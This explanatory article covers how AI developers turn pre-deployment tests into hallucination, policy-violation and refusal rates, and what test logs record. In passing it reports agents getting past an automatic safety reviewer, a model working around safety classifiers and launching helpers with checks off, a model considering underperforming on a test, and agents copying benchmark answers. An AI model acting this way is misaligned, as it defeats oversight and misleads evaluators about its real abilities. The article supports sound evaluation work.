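# Logging hallucinations, policy violations and confidence scores as evidence for releasing an AI model

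## What is tested before release and how a test becomes a number

In pre-deployment testing, an AI developer studies how a language model behaves before users get it or the developer's own staff use it widely. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. A model that acts over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, is called an agent. The developer runs the model on many prompts, records the responses and summarizes them as percentages that show how often the model stated something false, broke the company's rules or refused a request it should have met.

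Developers publish these percentages in a system card (some companies say "model card"), the report that accompanies a new model. The cards have become long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Developers also use the figures internally. OpenAI describes its safety evaluations as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

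### From prompt to decision

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% for the model on requests for harmful help. This figure can illustrate how a test becomes a number.

The first step is choosing the prompts. For this test Anthropic used requests that are harmful or plainly violate its usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. A companion set covers the same areas and languages with requests that sound sensitive but deserve an answer. The choice of prompts determines much of the result, since crude requests will produce a better rate than cunning ones.

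Next the developer chooses which version of the model to test and which settings to use. A model changes during training, and developers save copies of it, called snapshots. Anthropic ran this test on the final snapshot. The settings include the tools the model may use, how long it may reason before it answers, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic ran the test once with no system prompt through the API, the connection that programmers use. It ran the test again with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer site.

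| Claude model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |

The system prompt cuts Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. It also reverses the ranking. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 5 on the API but better on claude.ai, so which model is safer here depends on the settings.

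Settings matter just as much for factual errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test of 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Settings can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests nineteen days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), because it had misconfigured the tests.

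The developer then stores the prompt, settings, full output and grade together in a test record. The grader may be a person, a program that checks for an exact answer, or another language model following written instructions, and its strictness directly affects the rate. Anthropic deliberately grades the harmful-request test conservatively to reveal more kinds of failure. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave details on how to inject more safely. Many such responses actively discouraged drug use but still counted as failures because they included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have raised the 94.67% rate without any change in the model.

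The score is then a count divided by a total, so it depends on what the developer counts. In its tests of long conversations, Anthropic counts conversations, and a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. For its simulated mental-health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Suppose a model holds 20 conversations of ten messages each and writes one bad message in each of five conversations. It scores 97.5% by messages and 75% by conversations.

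A rate on its own means little, so the developer compares it with an earlier model's rate or with a limit it set in advance. Comparison with an earlier model works only if both models took the same test. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores in older cards with the new ones. Both companies therefore publish new scores for their older models next to the new model's. Such a comparison shows only whether the new model did better or worse than the old one. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better in its safety evaluations, which would also be true if Sol had done poorly and Astra only slightly better.

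Last, people decide whether the model moves forward. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public release. Reviewers may hold a model back or have it changed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries after tests showed that they resisted jailbreaks (prompts that aim to get around a model's refusals) less well than before.

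### What the metrics count

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, and a hallucination rate is meant to show how often a person who believes the model will be misled. Each test uses a narrower definition. OpenAI tests its models on past ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and it counts how many of the new responses contain any error and how many repeat the one the user flagged. A model could rarely repeat the flagged errors and still make many others.

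An abstention is a response in which the model says it does not know or declines to give a specific answer. Counting abstentions shows whether a model abstains when it lacks the knowledge, and whether it avoids errors only by abstaining. Anthropic uses AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model must answer from memory, and sorts the answers into correct, incorrect and abstention. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, with abstentions counted as zero, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could get that score with 57% right and no errors, or with 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Those models would be very different to rely on, so the card also gives the breakdown. Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

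A policy violation is a response or action that the developer's written rules forbid, and its rate measures how well the model keeps to those rules when someone asks it to break them. Cards often report the share of responses that passed instead, as with Anthropic's harmless response rate and OpenAI's "safe completion rate". Developers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the rules allow. The two rates have to be read together, because a model that refused everything would never facilitate harm but would be useless. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model leaned toward helping. Tested as an agent without the extra safeguards of the released product, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared, and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

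For agents, developers also count harmful actions, because an agent can write a polite final message after deleting the wrong files. One OpenAI test starts just after an automatic reviewer has blocked an agent's command as unsafe. The agent may stop or look for a safer route, but it fails if it retries much the same command or finds a way past the reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra failed in none.

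Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and measuring it shows how much a user can rely on the model's answers when it expresses high confidence. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. The cards cover calibration less than any other metric discussed here. Neither the hallucination chapter of the Astra card nor the honesty chapter of the Fable 5.1 card includes a calibration test. The GPT-5.5 card came somewhat closer. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that it included a count of overconfident answers on prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, and that the count had risen. OpenAI suspected that false alarms by the grader might explain the rise. Even an exact count of overconfident answers would not detect when a model has too little confidence in correct answers.

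### Two meanings of "confidence"

The word "confidence" has two unrelated uses in this field, and both can appear on the same page. One is the confidence score, which estimates how likely a single answer or label is to be right. For example, a model might name a city as the capital of Australia and add "90%", or a grader might mark a response as forbidden and give that label a score of 0.7.

A confidence interval shows how far a measured rate might lie from the rate the developer would get with an unlimited supply of similar prompts. If the whole test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain that underlying rate. Testing more cases makes the interval narrower. The interval is separate from the model's confidence in its own answers, so a developer can measure a very overconfident model's error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

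The ± figures in the table above are intervals of this second sort. On the API, Fable 5.1's interval ends at 95.40% and Opus 5's begins at 96.18%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports an appropriate response rate of 60% (± 14) for the new model and 54% (± 14) for Mythos 5. With intervals that wide, the six-point difference could easily be noise. The intervals account for the limited number of prompts, but not for grader errors or poorly chosen prompts.

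### Stress tests and prevalence estimates

Most of the rates in a system card come from stress tests, which are sets of hard cases that a developer assembles to find failures. A prevalence estimate measures how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, so it needs a sample of ordinary use. Both are reported as percentages, and a reader who mistakes one for the other can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

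In the Astra card, OpenAI says it built its main set of safety prompts around conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well. It warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." ("Production" means real use by customers.) OpenAI gives a similar warning about the conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, where it expects error rates to be much higher than the true rates.

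In an invented example, one conversation in 1,000 is hard, and the model fails in 20% of hard conversations and 0.01% of the rest. The failure rate is 20% on the stress test but about 0.03% across all use. If the developer improves the model so that it fails in only 10% of hard conversations, the stress test rate halves, while the rate across all use falls by about a third, to 0.02%, because the failure rate in easy conversations is unchanged.

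Hard cases also bias comparisons between models. If a developer tests on prompts that its old model failed, a new model of equal quality that fails on different prompts will look better. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, saying that earlier models' lower scores are expected because the attacks were designed to beat those models. The same caution seems to apply to any prompts drawn from an earlier model's mistakes, such as the user-flagged errors.

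Stress tests are still useful. If a model fails once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no failures about nine times in ten, and the developer will learn almost nothing about what the failure looks like. A stress test finds the failure quickly, so engineers can start fixing it.

Prevalence estimates are scarcer in the cards and have their own limits. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks turned off. That figure comes from real work, but it covers only the company's own use and includes only what the monitoring caught. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a method called deployment simulation, and cautions that its employees' work differs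 from what the public will do with the model.

### Four questions to ask of a rate

How useful a rate is depends on what the developer counted, who or what graded the cases, how many cases there were, and how closely they resemble real use. For example, in a test described in the Astra card, OpenAI had its models work in email, messaging, sales and other office software, and found a "misaligned outcome" in 3.0% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had the default instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

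The count pools seven kinds of harm, from unauthorized purchases to leaked data, so the total could fall while one of the worse kinds became more common. OpenAI does not state next to the results who or what graded them or how many cases each figure is based on, and it gives no confidence intervals. Astra leaked data in 4.3% of cases without the approval instructions and 4.5% with them, and a reader cannot tell whether the instructions made leaks slightly more common or the difference is due to chance. The drop from 8.0% to 3.0% is easier to believe, since Astra also did better on most of the separate kinds of harm. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, look-alike files and tangled permissions, so the 3.0% does not predict how often Astra will do damage in an ordinary office.

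## What a test log records

Readers of the Astra card cannot tell who or what graded the office-software test, but someone at OpenAI could probably find out from the test log, the file that collects the test records from a run. The developer's choice of what to put in those records limits what anyone can later check, explain or correct.

Here is an invented record in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. In it, a user asked for a translation of a propaganda leaflet, an automatic grader marked the reply as hate speech, and a human reviewer disagreed.

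```json
{
  "run_id": "run-0412",
  "time": "2026-11-18T14:07:33Z",
  "model_snapshot": "example-model-2026-11-15",
  "system_prompt": "consumer-app-v12",
  "safeguards": "off",
  "tools": ["web_search"],
  "reasoning_effort": "high",
  "temperature": 1.0,
  "prompt_source": "past conversation, names removed",
  "policy_category": "hate",
  "prompt": "Translate this 1930s leaflet for my history class: ...",
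  "tool_calls": [{"tool": "web_search", "query": "1930s leaflet slogans"}],
  "output": "Here is the leaflet in English: ...",
  "grader": {"model": "example-grader-3", "prompt_version": "hate-v7"},
  "label": "violation",
  "severity": 2,
  "confidence": 0.71,
  "human_override": {
    "label": "allowed",
    "reviewer": "r18",
    "reason": "The rules permit translating text the user supplies"
  }
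}
```

### What goes wrong without each field

Without the model snapshot, nobody can be certain which model earned a score, because a public name can cover more than one version. According to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat differs slightly from the one in the API. A score reported under one model's name can also include another model's answers. OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, which measures how well models help clinicians, and used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback when Fable's provider refused a request. Some of the answers behind Fable's 58.1% may therefore have come from Opus 5, and counting them would require a record of which model gave each answer.

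The system prompt and the safeguards can affect a test result more than the choice of model. Anthropic's two rates for Fable 5.1 on harmful requests seem contradictory unless the reader knows that the system prompt differed. In an OpenAI test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% (lower is better) on its own and 4.3% with Auto-review, a second model that blocks commands it judges unsafe. If the record omitted the safeguards, a reader could attribute the 4.3% to the model alone. One system card can contain results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI ran its main safety tests of Astra without system-level safeguards, while Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, attacked a version that had them.

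Whether a model's statement is false can depend on which tools it had. If a model writes that it checked a company's website, the grader needs to know whether the model had a working browser. One OpenAI test measures how often a model fails to admit that its search tool is unavailable. Missing tools can also make a capable model look weak. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

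Reasoning effort may explain a discrepancy in OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch post and system card appear to report the same test, in which OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the model's assigned task. The model attacked the target 48.2% of the time according to the post and 55.4% according to the card. The card's figure is for maximum reasoning effort, while the post's is selected from among effort levels, but a different grader or set of cases could also explain the gap. Sampling settings can also affect the results when someone repeats a test. Temperature, for example, controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, so a rerun at another temperature may give different answers even if the model hasn't changed.

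The prompt's source shows whether the model was trained on similar prompts. OpenAI generated half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. Without a source field, OpenAI could not compare the two halves, and a high refusal rate might mean only that Astra had been trained on similar attacks. The log also records the policy category, which lets a developer find the affected records when it changes a rule.

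The full transcript, including tool calls, lets a reader tell apart failures that share a label. When Sol failed the test that begins with a blocked command, it mostly retried much the same command. In 0.3% of all runs, however, it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup, which is more worrying.

A test log needs to include the grader's name and the version of the grader's instructions, because graders differ in strictness. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing what the grader saw, its rubric (the written criteria) and its decision.

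Developers are unlikely to leave the label out of a log, because they count labels to calculate the rate, but severity is easier to omit. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed internal coding work and found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories. A count of labels would have shown this increase but not how serious the misbehavior was. Nearly all of it was mild. On a scale from 0 to 4, each model reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4.

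The confidence score in the invented record shows how confident the grader was. A developer that stores this score can later send low-confidence cases to a human reviewer. If the test also collects the model's own confidence score, the record needs to include that too. Otherwise, measuring the model's calibration would require running the test again.

When a person overrides the grader's label, the log should keep both labels. Replacing the grader's label makes the measured rate more accurate but removes the evidence of the grader's mistake. The time and run identifier link records made under the same conditions, so a developer that discovers a wrong setting can find the results it affected. They can also reveal that someone ran a test five times and reported only the best result.

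### Existing log formats

Inspect is an open-source framework for running AI tests, made by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It writes a log for every task. The reference page, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, lists fields for the task version, dataset, model, generation settings, installed software and exact revision of the test code. Each test case has an entry that records the input, messages, output, scores, times, any other model that took over, and events such as tool calls. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for errors, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. When a reviewer corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score and records the reviewer's name and reason.

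A score in Inspect has a value, an extracted answer, an explanation, a reason and free-form metadata, according to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. Severity and confidence have no fields of their own, so a developer would put them in the metadata. The reason field separates the model's failures from the grader's. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes a run with one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one unreadable verdict from the grader. Inspect reports 50% accuracy because it counts only the first two cases. Inspect also has a "no answer" label, but by default it converts that label to zero before calculating accuracy, as it does a wrong answer. Counting abstentions therefore requires the individual scores.

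Inspect's log format is at version 2. The newest software release in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) is 0.3.287, from October 31. UK AISI published at least eleven releases that month, and some could change a score. One fixed two answer-matching graders that gave full marks when the reference answer reduced to an empty string. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines might shift. A third fixed a fault that could change the inputs and outputs recorded in the log when an agent later edited a message.

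OpenTelemetry is a general standard for recording what software does as it runs, and developers use it more for live products than for tests. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 of its conventions for generative AI gathered the system instructions, input messages and output messages into three fields, and version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results. TrueFoundry, another vendor, describes that event as holding a score, a label, an explanation and a link to the response. A separate evaluator must produce the grade that OpenTelemetry stores. OpenTelemetry records the text of conversations only if operators turn this on, and TrueFoundry advises them to decide first who can see the text and how long to keep it. Without the text, a reviewer cannot check the labels against the conversations.

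These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository (*Moved*). Before the move, *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* had the status "Development" and stated that programs built on version 1.36 or earlier should not change their default output. Two programs can therefore log the same call differently while both following the standard.

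Every Eval Ever is a format for sharing finished results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched it in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The paper *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that the format's database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each file has four blocks, which describe the source of the result, the model, the generation settings and the meaning of the scores, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Contributors can choose whether to add the output for each prompt and can leave fields blank. This makes old results easy to include, but a file may contain little more than an average.

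In May 2026 the schema was at version 0.2.2, which developers of the web-publishing system Drupal adopted for their own test results. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* explains that this version rejects unknown fields at the top level, so the developers put their own fields in slots named "additional_details".

| Part of the record | Inspect | OpenTelemetry | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
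| Model and settings | Model, generation settings, any fallback model | Provider, requested model, request settings | Model, hosted or local, generation settings |
| System prompt | In the stored messages | Own field | No block of its own |
| Safeguards | Inspect's own approval rules and monitors | Custom field | Additional details |
| Tools and transcript | Messages and events | Tool definitions, calls and messages, if switched on | Optional output for each prompt |
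| Prompt source and category | Dataset and case number; category in metadata | Custom field | Source of the result; category in additional details |
| Grader | Grader, its settings and code revision | Explanation of the score; grader version in a custom field | How to interpret the score |
| Label | Value and reason | Score and label | Score |
| Severity and confidence | Metadata | Custom field | Additional details |
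| Human override | Score history with author and reason | Custom field | Additional details |
| Time and run identifier | Both | Time and conversation identifier | Source block |

Inspect comes closest to the invented record, since its makers designed it for tests. But developers still have to decide for themselves how to record severity, confidence and the safeguards of their commercial products. If two developers do this differently, outsiders will struggle to compare those fields.

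### What logs add to scores

Developers often report only whether an agent completed its task. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such scores show what an agent achieved, but that logs are needed to see how and why. A company that releases an agent because of a high score assumes that the score reflects ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will work safely. The score alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

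The reported cases, mostly from 2025 models, include scores that were too high or too low. Web-browsing agents copied a benchmark's answers from a public dataset, and coding agents looked up the repaired code in the project's history. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict numerical limits in another benchmark lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. A correct score can still mislead about usefulness. Project maintainers would have rejected about half the passing solutions in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs. A correct score can also hide danger, as when the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the option of underperforming on a test. The model then answered honestly, so its final answer looked the same as one produced without that reasoning.

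Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers, looks things up in a database and must follow a written policy. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The score, pass∧5, estimates the share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would score only 59% (0.9⁵).

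The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They gave two language models the full logs and the answer key, asked them whether each failure was the agent's fault, and then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

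That doubling comes almost entirely from removing failures. On average, the agents passed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks (20.8%) and 10 of the 25 that remained (40.0%), so they had passed only about 2% of the flawed tasks. We would expect such a low rate if the answer keys were wrong. But the search started from tasks that agents failed, and the automated check skipped every run marked as a success, so it could not find flaws that raised scores. The corrected figure is probably closer to the truth than the original, but it may be somewhat too high.

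The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass∧5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but a gap that large would matter to a company choosing a customer-service agent.

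Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-designed benchmark needs log analysis, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also respond to the objection that automated log analysis repeats the original problem by using language models as graders. They argue that looking for one behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. Their results only partly support this. A human check confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. The models found nearly all the flawed tasks but raised many false alarms, so people still had to read the logs.

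A log records an agent's reasons only if the agent writes them down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra's logs will still show which commands it ran, but may contain less evidence of why.

The researchers concede that log analysis is "costly in time and money to conduct well". Someone has to write the rubric, test it against human judgments and pay for models to read transcripts that can run to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Publishing logs can also expose private conversations and trade secrets, and leaked test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

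*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing models' answers to individual test questions as standard practice. It introduces an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 questions from widely used benchmarks. Safety prompts based on users' conversations would be much harder to publish.

### Two corrections to published scores

In the GPT-5.5 card, the new model scored 0.868 on hard prompts about hate, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. On those figures, the failure rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text that contained forbidden content. Its policies allow such translations, so the model had not violated them. Someone had to compare the failed cases with the policy to find this out, because the average score could not show why they failed.

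OpenAI left 0.868 in the table with an asterisk and did not print a corrected score. Readers therefore know that the figure is too low, but not whether GPT-5.5 did better or worse than GPT-5.4.

The second correction concerns HealthBench, the health tests that OpenAI misconfigured for GPT-6 Astra. The model's score on HealthBench Professional was 63.4% in the launch post and is 64.7% in the system card as revised on September 22, 2026. The correction increased Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. OpenAI does not explain in the card's change log which setting was wrong or how it noticed. Stored settings make such a mistake much easier to trace, because the developer can compare the faulty run's settings with the intended ones.

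Both corrections favored the new model. That may be a coincidence, but developers have more reason to investigate a surprisingly bad score than a surprisingly good one, so grading errors that raise a model's score could go unnoticed for longer. Developers could guard against this by also checking a random sample of the cases that passed.

### Why scores from different system cards do not compare

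OpenAI's warning against comparing scores across cards follows from how it calculates them. If it tightens a policy, a response that used to pass becomes a violation. A new grader may read the same policy more strictly. A new dataset may be harder, and OpenAI replaced its older safety prompts because its models were scoring close to perfect on them. The definition of success can also change. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI checked whether the model's output on hard prompts broke its policies, and for the Astra card it also checked the model's actions.

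A new scoring formula can reverse a ranking even when the answers stay the same. Long answers can score higher on HealthBench because they have more chances to meet the grader's criteria, so OpenAI adjusted the scores for length in the GPT-5.5 card. The adjustment deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so its score fell 13.3 points, from 64.2 to 50.9. This moved it from first to last among the five models in the table.

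OpenAI also adopted a new implementation of HealthBench for that card and recalculated the older models' scores. The recalculated scores are comparable with GPT-5.5's but may differ from those in earlier cards. The older models themselves may also have changed, since OpenAI takes its comparison figures from their latest versions.

A developer with stored transcripts can separate some of these effects by applying the new policy and grader to an old model's saved answers. Any change in the score then comes from the grading. If the prompts have changed, the developer has to run the old model again, which is possible only if they kept the snapshot and recorded the settings.

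## How hallucination rates are defined and measured

Even with a complete log, a developer has to decide which answers count as hallucinations and what total to divide their number by. These decisions can change the rate more than replacing the model would, and two figures both called a "hallucination rate" may measure different things.

The arithmetic behind a hallucination rate is easiest to follow with short factual questions that a model answers from memory, such as what year a court issued a ruling. Each question has one correct answer, so the grader only has to compare the model's answer with a reference.

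### Four formulas for one log

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 such questions. It gets 600 right, 50 partly right and 150 wrong, and abstains on the other 200.

The model answers 15% of all questions wrongly, so a person who asks one of these questions has a 15% chance of getting a false answer. Abstaining lowers this rate, and a model that never answered would score 0%.

If the developer leaves out the abstentions, the error rate is 150 wrong answers out of 800 attempted questions, or 18.75%. This rate is the most useful one for someone deciding whether to trust an answer the model has given.

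The developer could also divide the 150 wrong answers by the 400 questions that the model did not get fully right, which gives 37.5%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses this formula for the "hallucination rate" in its AA-Omniscience test. This rate measures how often the model states something false when it fails to give the right answer, but not how often it fails.

Finally, the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Here it is 60 − 15, or 45.

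The table shows how these figures change in two cases. In the first, the model learns the answers to 100 questions on which it used to abstain. In the second, the model stays the same, but the tester removes 200 easy questions that the model got right.

| Measure | Original log | Model learns 100 answers | Tester removes 200 easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ÷ all questions (accuracy) | 60% | 70% | 50% |
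| Wrong ÷ all questions | 15% | 15% | 18.75% |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 18.75% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not fully right | 37.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Right − wrong (net score) | 45 | 55 | 31.25 |

Learning 100 answers makes the model more useful and adds no errors, yet its hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis formula rises to 50%. The rate rises because the model now fails to answer fewer questions correctly, and the same 150 errors make up half of them. Removing the easy questions worsens every figure except the Artificial Analysis rate.

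Another oddity is that the Artificial Analysis rate would rise whether the 50 partly right answers were counted as right or wrong. It would go from 37.5% to 42.9% if a lenient grader accepted them all, because the denominator would shrink, and to 50% if a strict grader rejected them all.

The same formulas can be applied to real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, and the older o4-mini on 1%. The net scores, and the rates below the abstention row that aren't shares of all questions, are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

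| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right ÷ all questions (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Abstentions ÷ all questions | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not right | 33% | 99% |
| Right − wrong (net score) | −4 | −51 |

OpenAI treats the share of all questions answered wrongly as the hallucination rate. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini is lower than o4-mini's on every measure, but by different margins. It is about a third of o4-mini's on the Artificial Analysis formula and about 70% of o4-mini's when only attempted questions are counted. More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong, so a reader who took its 33% rate on the Artificial Analysis formula to mean that a third of its answers were false would trust it too much. Accuracy alone would slightly favor o4-mini, but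 OpenAI argues that ranking models by accuracy encourages guessing.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built the original test. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the poor ones.

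The agent first asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because many cases have done so, it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, since the answer depends on knowing one web page rather than Python. The test's developers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough, so the resulting error rates come from a stress test rather than ordinary use.

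The model has no search tool or documents. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Few people add such an instruction when they use a chatbot, so a model may guess more readily in practice than in this test.

Another language model then labels each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For one question, the model being tested must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so the grader should mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model replies that it is not certain, the grader should mark the question as not attempted.

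Testing a model's memory is useful even though many products now let models search the web. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to recognize what an acronym stands for. A model that can identify questions it can't answer from memory can also search only when necessary. But a company whose product always searches still needs to test the product with search turned on.

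In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the set to 3,000 questions. It removed those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version because its questions are harder, as in the invented log after the tester removed the easy questions.

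Artificial Analysis publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private. At launch, the 86 models it had tested scored on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The public questions are thus a fair sample of the whole. If models later do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, training on the published answers would be a likely explanation.

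### Why the most accurate model can have a high rate

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 against Fable's 46. Artificial Analysis puts Carbon's hallucination rate at 11%. The formulas imply that Fable answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. They also imply that Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and that it abstained or gave a partly right answer on more than a third.

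Fable therefore gives nine more right answers than Carbon in every hundred questions, but also 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. Fable is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true for someone who checks every answer anyway.

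Training can make a model more accurate by teaching it more facts without lowering its hallucination rate, which depends on what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. Training can also lower the hallucination rate without improving accuracy. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis attributed the accuracy to the model's size, since larger models tend to recall more facts, and found that it was as likely as its predecessor to answer instead of admitting uncertainty.

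More knowledge can make it harder for a model to recognize its limits. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, but a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

Gemini 3 Pro's figures also show how easy the rate is to misread. The 53% and the 88% add up to more than 100% because they have different denominators. The model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, not 88%. The Decoder defined the rate as "the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that would be 100% for every model.

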